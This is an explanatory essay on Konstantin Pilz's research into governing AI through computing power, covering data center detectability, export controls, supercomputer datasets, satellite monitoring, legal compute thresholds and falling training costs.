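# Konstantin Pilz's case for governing AI through compute, and its limits

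## Why does Pilz think computing power can be governed?

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge of it, to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of chips to do the arithmetic that trains or runs an AI model. The most capable models need tens of thousands of specialized chips working as one system, inside large industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. A government can find, count and withhold such equipment far more easily than it can control software or ideas. Several governments already govern compute through export controls on chips, public funding for national supercomputers and reporting rules for very large clusters.

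Konstantin Pilz has supplied part of the factual basis for this approach through publications on data centers, their power consumption, the largest AI supercomputers and the falling cost of training. According to two undated profiles, *Konstantin Pilz* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and *Konstantin F. Pilz* from Just Security, Pilz has a biology degree from Leipzig University and has been a master's candidate in security studies at Georgetown and a research assistant at CSET, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

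Pilz had a much larger role in one of the two works that matter most here than in the other. They led *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry based on about 400 hours of study, conversations with industry experts and a trade conference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument for compute governance. Pilz is one of its 19 authors but not one of its eight primary ones, and according to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

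In the survey, Pilz argues briefly that AI systems need compute and that developers train and run large models almost exclusively in data centers. Whoever tracks data centers can therefore estimate what different actors are able to build. Pilz also finds training the most worrying stage for safety, so governing the places where it happens "could contribute" to responsible use. Sastry and colleagues develop this argument much more fully.

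### What compute buys, and why it differs from data and algorithms

Training a model means repeatedly passing data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Using more FLOP has fairly regularly produced better models. Researchers plotted language models' error at predicting the next word against the compute used in training and found that the error falls roughly as a power law, *L* ≈ *a* · *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *L* is the error, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Reducing the error by a given proportion therefore always requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. These scaling laws predict the error, not any particular skill, and Sastry and colleagues caution that performance on individual tasks can jump unexpectedly.

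Developers have acted on this pattern. The compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), the short version of the argument from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, opens with the same figure. Cheaper chips explain little of this growth, since the number of operations a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, a 40- to 90-fold gain over the period. Sastry and colleagues attribute most of the rest to larger clusters and the money to build them. That spending is still growing, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's total for compute clusters at the biggest US technology companies at about $670 billion.

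Data and algorithms also affect a model's quality, but they are information. Once someone has published a dataset or a training method, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained models are hard to control for the same reason, since a thief who obtains the file of learned numbers has the whole model. A chip, by contrast, has a finite throughput, and nobody else can use the capacity that one person is using.

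### Four properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can be governed because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input to training (data, algorithms or skilled people) "high" on any of them. These ratings are judgments, so the argument depends on the physical and economic facts behind them.

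Pilz's own research contributes most to the argument that large concentrations of compute are detectable. A server with eight H100s, Nvidia's processor for AI work, draws 10.2 kilowatts. From this Pilz and Heim calculated that a typical new data center of 20 megawatts (MW) could host about 16,000 such chips. By the same calculation, 100,000 chips would draw about 128 MW before cooling and power conversion, as much as well over 100,000 US households. All that electricity becomes heat, which chillers or cooling towers have to remove. A large site also needs its own substation, backup generators and a building of 10,000 to 100,000 square meters, and its owner must obtain permits and an allocation of grid power.

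Few buildings fit this description. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers existed worldwide in 2023, but that only about 400 had a capacity between 10 and 100 MW and about 140 exceeded 100 MW. They reached the figure for the largest sites by adding up those that big technology companies report and checking the total against the industry's electricity use. The estimates are quite uncertain, with a 70% confidence interval of 225 to 1,100 for the 10 to 100 MW group. Construction since then has surely raised the numbers, but a regulator would still start from a list of hundreds of sites.

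Even after a large data center is found, it may be unclear whether it is used for AI. Most run websites, banking and storage, and Pilz and Heim concede that AI clusters are hard to tell from general-purpose ones without knowing which hardware is inside. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner could hide a cluster underground or within another industrial facility, at extra cost. The survey also relies on public data from the United States and Europe, and Pilz warns that its findings probably do not fully apply to China, where an outside government would most want to look.

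Computing power is excludable because whoever holds an AI chip can cut off its power or network connection. Developers must either hold the chips they use or rent time on them, and even a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the operator notices. Most AI developers rent. By Pilz and Heim's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 34%, 21% and 11% of the cloud market in 2023, so three companies could refuse service to a large share of would-be customers.

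Quantifiability means that officials can count chips and look up their speed. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second (FLOP/s), for 90 days, and keeps them at 40% of full speed on average. An H100's rated peak at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training, is 990 trillion FLOP/s, so the assumed speed is realistic. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is:

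100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

That is three times the amount at which a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government. Some of the inputs are easier for an outsider to learn than others. Chip count and rated speed are facts about hardware, and together with the number of days they set an upper limit, here about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Only the operator knows the utilization, and at 30% the total falls to 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Chips also work faster at lower numerical precision, so a FLOP count means little unless the precision is stated. The upper limit shows only what the cluster could have done in the period. Only internal records can show whether the owner used it for one large model, fifty small ones or serving customers.

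The fourth property, concentration, makes the other three easier to use. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Among manufacturers that make chips to other companies' designs, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips, and Samsung made the rest. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly add supply. Regulation would also cover only a small share of chips. In 2022, data center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate whose method Heim and Pilz explain separately.

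### Three uses

Governments regulate most products by acting on harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues expect them to do this for AI as well as regulating compute, but think rules on use are too weak alone against the gravest dangers. Running one copy of a finished model takes little compute, so copies are hard to trace once someone has leaked or stolen them. Some harms also spread beyond the place where a model runs. For example, a user who obtains the design of a new pathogen can pass it to anyone. Training a frontier model, by contrast, happens in a few places and takes months of visible effort. Sastry and colleagues conclude from this that control over compute could strengthen three capacities.

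They call the first use visibility, the ability to know who is building what. Cloud companies could verify and report the identities of customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Chipmakers and resellers could record each transfer of an AI chip in an international registry, and each chip could carry an identifier. Operators could tell regulators roughly what a cluster is doing without opening customers' data, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, while one that trains a model mostly reads local files. Visibility is the use closest to Pilz's own work, since *Compute at Scale* presents data centers as a way to "estimate & monitor the capabilities of different actors".

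Allocation means changing who gets compute. Governments already do this through subsidized access for universities and export controls. A bolder option is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most new AI chips at market price, then sell or lease them at a rate that keeps AI progress in step with safety work. The authors acknowledge that the reserve would raise prices, tie up capital in hardware that loses value every year, and give its managers the power to set the speed of AI progress.

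The proposals for enforcement rely on controls built into the hardware. Manufacturers could limit how fast a chip communicates with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could join thousands of them into an unapproved training cluster. Another design gives each chip a digital license that a regulator renews periodically, and the chip slows or stops if the license lapses. A third requires several parties to approve a large training run with cryptographic signatures before it can start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call all of this highly speculative, and a remote off-switch would be an obvious target for hackers.

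The paper endorses no specific policy, and its authors differ widely on which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, so these proposals should not be read as Pilz's program. In the work he led, Pilz repeatedly makes the narrower claim that large-scale AI depends on identifiable facilities and that those facilities reveal something about their owners' capabilities. The only policy remark in *Compute at Scale* is that data centers "may present an opportunity" for monitoring and regulation, and fuller treatment is left to a follow-up piece.

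### Export controls as a test of excludability

The United States has tested excludability in practice. In October 2022 it banned selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment for making them, and it updated the rules a year later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account, identifies the concept of compute governance as one of the two main sources of these controls. If withholding chips worked as simply as the theory suggests, the controls should have kept the restricted chips out of China.

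By early 2024, Sastry and colleagues had described buyers trying to get around the controls by smuggling chips, buying chips just below the performance limit, and renting controlled chips through the cloud. To keep scarce supplies from reaching unauthorized users, CNAS (2026) recommended location verification, which checks where a chip is, and tighter controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

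Such workarounds narrow the claim that access to compute can be denied, but they do not refute it. Whoever holds a chip controls who can use it, so an exporting government loses that control once a reseller abroad takes delivery. Customs officers have to intercept the chips before then, while a cloud provider keeps its chips and can cut off a customer in seconds. Large shipments are still harder to hide. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example fill 12,500 servers, which are harder to move secretly than a few hundred. The amount of smuggling therefore matters more than whether it happens at all, but that amount is hard to establish without something like the registry or the location checks, neither of which the 2022 controls included.

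Denying a country chips also gives it a reason to stop depending on the supplier. After the first controls, Huawei released phones with a Chinese-made 7-nanometer-generation chip, which some observers saw as a sign that the controls were speeding up China's independence. Others replied that China had pursued independence long before 2022, and both can be true. Either way, the worry for compute governance is that a second supply chain outside US influence would weaken the concentration that the other three properties depend on.

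### Risks and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues are unusually frank about the harm their proposals could do. Most of private life now involves computing, so monitoring it could expose personal information. Collecting reports on training runs would also put commercial secrets in one place, making them a target for spies and competitors. The digital economy accounts for about a tenth of US output and grew largely because nobody needed permission to compute. A reporting threshold that applies to a handful of companies today could burden much of the industry as ordinary use of compute rises. Their gravest concern is concentration of power. A state that decides who may use large clusters could favor allies or suppress dissent, and large companies could try to capture the regulator to keep rivals out.

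They propose five guardrails in reply. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and favor techniques that disclose as little as possible, ideally only whether a computation complied with the rules. They should reserve advance controls for harms too large for later fines or compensation to make up for. Governments should also review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. Finally, they should write limits on the regulator into law, with public consultation on draft rules, independent inspectors and protection for whistleblowers.

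The first guardrail does the most to protect ordinary users. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough compute for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost at least $100 million. Their estimate is cautious, since the prices and chip speeds in their own footnote imply about $520 million. No hobbyist or university laboratory spends close to either amount. The reply to the concern about concentrated power is weaker, because consultation and inspectors restrain only a government that already respects them. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that compute governance could entrench authoritarian regimes.

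Even the first guardrail depends on a distinction between AI chips and consumer chips that may not last. Someone could in principle link many gaming processors to train a model, though in 2024 the authors judged the most dispersed version of this technically infeasible. In their view, extending the controls to every computer would do too much harm to privacy and economic growth and concentrate too much power. If consumer hardware became good enough for dangerous training, they would want governments to turn to other tools.

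## How much AI computing power can be seen, and what would reporting rules add?

A large cluster is hard to hide from someone looking for it, but before 2025 nobody had published a systematic list of AI clusters. The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, relies on owners to submit their machines and tests them on high-precision arithmetic that AI training doesn't need. Analysts who sell data on AI clusters seldom disclose their methods. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Pilz led the project, and all three co-authors list an affiliation with Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI.

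The dataset counts a system as an AI supercomputer if its AI chips are on one campus and reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The team ran automated Google searches for phrases like "GPU cluster", which returned more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible clusters, and people checked these by hand. The team added entries from the Top500 and from Epoch AI's list of notable AI models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

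Owners rarely publish power or cost, so for most systems Pilz and colleagues calculated both from the chips. For power, they multiplied the number of chips by the rated power of one chip, by 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment, and by a factor for cooling and power conversion that had fallen to 1.10 by 2025. Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 Nvidia chips rated at 700 watts each, which gives:

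200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

The power estimates closely matched the figures that owners had reported. The cost estimates are less precise because large buyers negotiate prices in private. The authors expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate nine times out of ten.

In a fit to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they began operating, performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Power needs grew 2.0-fold a year and hardware cost 1.9-fold. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 28,000 chips that needed 13 MW and performed 3.46 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which had 57 times the performance, needed about 300 MW and used an estimated $7 billion of hardware.

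Companies' share of the computing performance in the dataset also rose, from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Pilz and colleagues warn that officials increasingly lack data on their own country's AI infrastructure now that companies run most of it. The United States hosted about 75% of the performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. Customers abroad can rent many of these systems through the cloud, so a system's location doesn't show who uses it.

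### Conspicuous but unrecorded

All these shares come from a dataset that the authors estimate covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They reached this range by comparing their chip counts with outside estimates of chip production and company purchases. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's reported stock of H100s and none of Apple's. It has between a fifth and just over a third of all the H100s made by the end of 2024, but less than 4% of the AI chips that Google designs for itself.

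Pilz and colleagues also looked up the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible machine for 12 of them. Three of the 12 machines entered the dataset only because someone had reported on the training run, and another three matches are unconfirmed. The runs without a match include those for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Company secrecy explains much of the gap. A firm may gain attention by advertising its most impressive cluster, but it has little reason to list the others, and vagueness keeps competitors uncertain. Chinese owners have a further motive, because announcements of Chinese supercomputers frequently led to US sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500. Chinese announcements often omit the type or number of chips, and some combine several sites into one total. Pilz and colleagues withheld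 their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had later disappeared or been replaced by malware.

The search's low coverage is a stronger argument against relying on voluntary disclosure than against the claim that compute is detectable. The search could find a cluster only if somebody had written about it, so a building visible from the road could still be missing from every public list. Colossus needs as much power as 250,000 US households, and a site of that size leaves traces at the utility and the permit office.

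It also makes some of the findings less certain than others. The shift toward companies is probably real, because companies publish less than governments do and the dataset would understate their share. The split between countries is less certain. China was the only country for which the authors found an outside total to compare with their own, and the dataset's coverage there rose from 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. That change alone could considerably alter China's apparent share.

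### What satellites and permits now show

Searching for the buildings reveals much more. In November 2025, separately from Pilz's paper, Epoch AI launched a public database built on satellite images and permits. It started with 13 US sites that held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46% coverage on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's latest ranking covers 99 sites, whose computing equipment can draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW).

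The analysts find candidate sites through news, company announcements and local permit databases, then examine them in overhead images. They can tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units, backup generators and substation. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to calculate the power of the computers inside. At a Google site in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. About 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but some errors can be much larger. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 GW because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

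These data show that the leading AI system in June 2026 was larger in every respect than Pilz and colleagues had forecast. They extended their growth rates from Colossus and predicted a system with about 300,000 chips, 600 MW and $14 billion of hardware. They rounded down a little, since 15 months of growth at those rates gives 360,000 chips, 710 MW and nearly $16 billion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a second Memphis site that had reached the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips by mid-June.

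| | Colossus, March 2025 | Extrapolation for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | about 440,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 300 MW | 600 MW | about 1,000 to 1,300 MW |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $14 billion | about $25 billion |

Epoch AI puts the site's power at 946 MW, excluding cooling, and its cost at $35.8 billion, including buildings and land. The last column of the table adds 10 to 40% to the power for cooling and other overhead, and counts only the $26 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI attributes to computing hardware. The chip count is the sum of the batches that the site's owner, now called SpaceXAI, disclosed in a filing to investors.

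The forecast would have been too low even without Colossus 2. In late May, Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than the extrapolation. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in Pilz's dataset. Definitions may explain part of the difference, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, even if no network connects them. Pilz and colleagues had called their method simplistic and noted that the growth rate of company-owned systems alone, 2.7-fold a year, would give higher values. That rate gives about 690,000 H100-equivalents, still well short of the largest site. A government planning around the 2025 trend would have underestimated the largest site by half within 15 months.

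Satellite images show how much power a site can use, but not which chips are inside. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 MW, but Epoch AI now assumed that the mix of chips included older and weaker models. On the revised figures, a megawatt at Colossus 2 supports more than four times as much computing as a megawatt at Wuhu, so an analyst who knows only a site's power could be far off about what its owner can train. Smaller sites are easy to miss, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Images also can't show who is using the chips, and AI companies rent much of their compute, often under secret terms.

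### What owners and cloud providers could report

Owners already know all of this. Pilz and colleagues mention as "one option" that governments could require companies to disclose how powerful their biggest clusters are and how much computing infrastructure they own in total. They give the suggestion one sentence near the end of the paper and don't say who would collect the reports, how often, or what would happen to a company that lied.

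Epoch AI could estimate the power of the Colossus 2 site from its cooling equipment and gas turbines, but the number and models of chips came from SpaceX's S-1 filing, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. A reporting rule would give officials similar information about companies that aren't about to sell shares, without necessarily making it public. The images would still be useful, because a regulator could compare a declared chip count with the visible cooling equipment and ask questions if the two didn't match.

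A reporting rule applies only within the country that adopts it. If the United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's capacity, a US rule could cover most of it, but it would reveal little about China, where public data is thinnest. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments collect intelligence on other countries' computing capacity, which could also make future international agreements on AI easier to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one of several verification methods. The Wuhu revision suggests that images alone might not be enough, because an agreement limiting computing power would need evidence about chips, and a party accused of a breach could dispute an estimate based on cooling fans.

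A list of clusters and owners would still leave out the customers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) discusses how cloud providers could help fill this gap. They could introduce more extensive "know your customer" checks, like those banks use to establish who is behind an account. They could also watch for suspicious activity and prepare ways to quickly shut down a model that is causing harm. As a precedent for cutting off a customer, the paper cites Amazon, which stopped hosting the social media site Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

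In making this case, Pilz and co-authors assume that the worst risks come from the most capable models and that capability follows from training compute. Customer checks have two further weaknesses. They don't cover a developer that owns its cluster, and a customer could split its work among several providers so that none sees an unusually large order. To address the second problem, providers would have to report to a common authority, which would again raise the privacy concerns discussed in the previous section. But there may be no good substitute for such a scheme when customers are foreign. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without one, the US government cannot know how China is using compute.

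### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have mostly decided who has to report by setting compute thresholds, either on the FLOP used to train a model or on the FLOP/s of a cluster.

| Law | Threshold | Who has duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per model; 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s per cluster | Developers and cluster owners | Revoked in January 2025 |
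| EU AI Act (2024) | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per model | Developers | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per model | Developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per model | Developers | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order came closest to what Pilz and colleagues later suggested. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the capacity threshold had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government. This threshold applied to machines in a single data center with fast network connections between them. The order also had a lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

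A cluster at the order's main threshold for clusters, 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, completes 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second when it runs at 40% of full speed. At that rate, it reaches the main threshold for models, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in 29 days. The cluster rule thus covered anyone who could train a reportable model in about a month, and it applied before any training began. The same cluster would pass the European threshold in three days.

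When President Biden signed the order in October 2023, the leading system in Pilz's table, the US government's Frontier, had 1.44 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, about a seventh of the order's threshold for clusters. The Meta cluster that led in June 2024 had about a quarter of the threshold. Colossus, at 1.98 × 10<sup>20</sup>, had nearly twice the threshold in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order. Reaching the threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and by June 2026 about two dozen of the sites in Epoch AI's data had at least that much computing power. The order didn't specify a precision, and at 8 bits half as many chips would be enough. Even so, the rule would have produced a list short enough for a small office to manage.

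The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do little to fill the gaps in Pilz's dataset, because none of them requires the owner of a large cluster to declare it. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the two state laws bind only model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered compute providers.

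As of early December 2026, Congress had considered compute thresholds but not enacted any. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, 2026, would set duties that increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its lowest tier has no minimum revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, welcomes this because an earlier draft law considered only revenue, which would have let a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell train frontier models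 without any obligations. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The right threshold remains in dispute. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to another draft bill that set it at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has a point about the present frontier, since a cluster half the size of the 2025 Colossus could pass that threshold in three days. Whether a fixed threshold can work for long also depends on how fast training gets cheaper. Pilz doesn't argue for a particular threshold in *Compute at Scale*, in the 2023 paper on compute efficiency or in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The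 dataset's 1% cutoff rises with the leading system, but Pilz and colleagues use it to choose which machines to study and don't propose it as a legal standard.

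## What happens to the case as training gets cheaper?

A compute threshold or a register of large clusters helps only while dangerous models need that much compute. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz and colleagues examine what happens as such models need less. The paper, to which Pilz and Heim contributed equally, dates from 2023. A shorter version appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2025.

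Training a program to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by a factor of almost four a year on average.

### One improvement, two effects

The paper treats training as two conversions. A developer invests *i* dollars, and hardware price performance, *f*<sub>h</sub>, determines how many operations the money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*<sub>a</sub>, then determines what performance *p* those operations yield:

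*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a language model's error at predicting the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working code. The paper assumes that a model gains a given capability once its performance passes some level.

Both functions improve over time, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get more out of each operation. As long as extra operations help at all, every budget then buys better performance than it did a year earlier, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Reaching last year's performance also takes a smaller budget, which they call the access effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left. Pilz and colleagues credit the idea to Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who described both effects for improvements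 in how efficiently AI systems learn from data.

The basic model has three simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, all actors benefit equally from improvements, and nobody can use an AI model somebody else trained.

As an invented example, suppose a capability costs $1,024 million to train, the cost falls by three-quarters each year, and three actors have budgets of $1,024 million, $64 million and $1 million.

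| Time | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it | Value of the leader's budget at year-0 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,024 million | The leader | $1.0 billion |
| After 2 years | $64 million | Also the $64 million actor | $16.4 billion |
| After 5 years | $1 million | Also the $1 million actor | $1.05 trillion |

The leader still outspends the other two 16-fold and 1,024-fold, so it keeps reaching new capabilities first while the old ones spread. The delay before a follower catches up with a given capability depends only on the spending gap and the speed of the cost decline:

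delay in years = log(spending gap) / log(yearly fall in cost)

### What this does to a fixed threshold

A legal threshold in FLOP counts operations, so the two sources of cheaper training affect it differently. If algorithms alone improve threefold a year, a capability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes a ninth of that after two years, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer could then reproduce it while staying far below a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. After three years it would take 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below even the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

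Cheaper hardware doesn't change the number of FLOP needed to train a model, but it lets more developers afford them. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold fails to cover more of the models it was meant to cover, while more companies can afford to cross it. Lowering the threshold would bring back some of the missed models but would also cover still more companies.

### When the assumptions fail

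Leaders have increased their spending. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that spending on training has more recently grown around 2.6-fold a year. If the leader in the example increased its spending at that rate and the others kept theirs constant, it would be spending $6.9 billion after two years. A capability it discovered then would take 3.4 years to reach the $64 million actor, instead of two.

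Secrecy has a similar effect. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Such advances now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. Developers have since become more secretive. When METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

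Even a published algorithm can give an advantage to developers who can afford more compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separate advances that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs. They put the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the second group. In their small experiments, the scale-independent advances together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5, while the scale-dependent ones initially made results worse. They conclude that restricting hardware can slow progress but can't stop all of it.

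When performance on a task has a ceiling, the leader's advantage shrinks as costs fall and others catch up. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves them very little. A leader may still keep its market if its customers are locked in, or in fields such as trading, where a tiny edge over a rival is worth a lot.

The third assumption, that actors only use what they train, is the least realistic. A developer can publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or have them stolen, and can't take them back in either case. In the example, if the $64 million actor published its model, the $1 million actor would have the capability after two years instead of five, and would need only enough compute to run the model.

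Some dangerous models have never needed much compute to train. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train. That is a millionth of the threshold in the US state laws, and a thousandth of the lower threshold that the 2023 executive order set for biological models. Similar tools could help someone design a weapon, and no plausible compute threshold would cover them.

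### How long the head start lasts

The length of the delay depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Redwood Research estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys grows around 1.35-fold a year. At these rates, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's budget would reach a given capability about 13 months after the leader, though the interval allows for anything from eight months to nearly three years. A developer with a thousandth of the budget would take 2.7 years by the central estimate.

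These estimates may also overstate how much small developers gain. Epoch AI's essay suggests that much of the apparent progress comes from better data, or from a few algorithms whose benefits grow with scale. In one experiment it describes, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this with public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, in training runs of up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, slightly below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. For small developers who rely on what others publish, the access effect may therefore be much slower than the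 best guess suggests.

Progress at the frontier has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss is a model's error at predicting unseen text before any later training, which is almost exactly what Pilz and colleagues mean by performance. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

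But a company can lower loss by spending more or by training more efficiently, so the break doesn't show how much cheaper a given model has become. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that the break occurred because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. That seems plausible, and it would make the recent slope a poor guide to the next few years.

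A separate METR study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, according to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Pilz and colleagues had suggested in a 2023 footnote that leaders might use their best models to improve their own compute efficiency, which would widen their lead.

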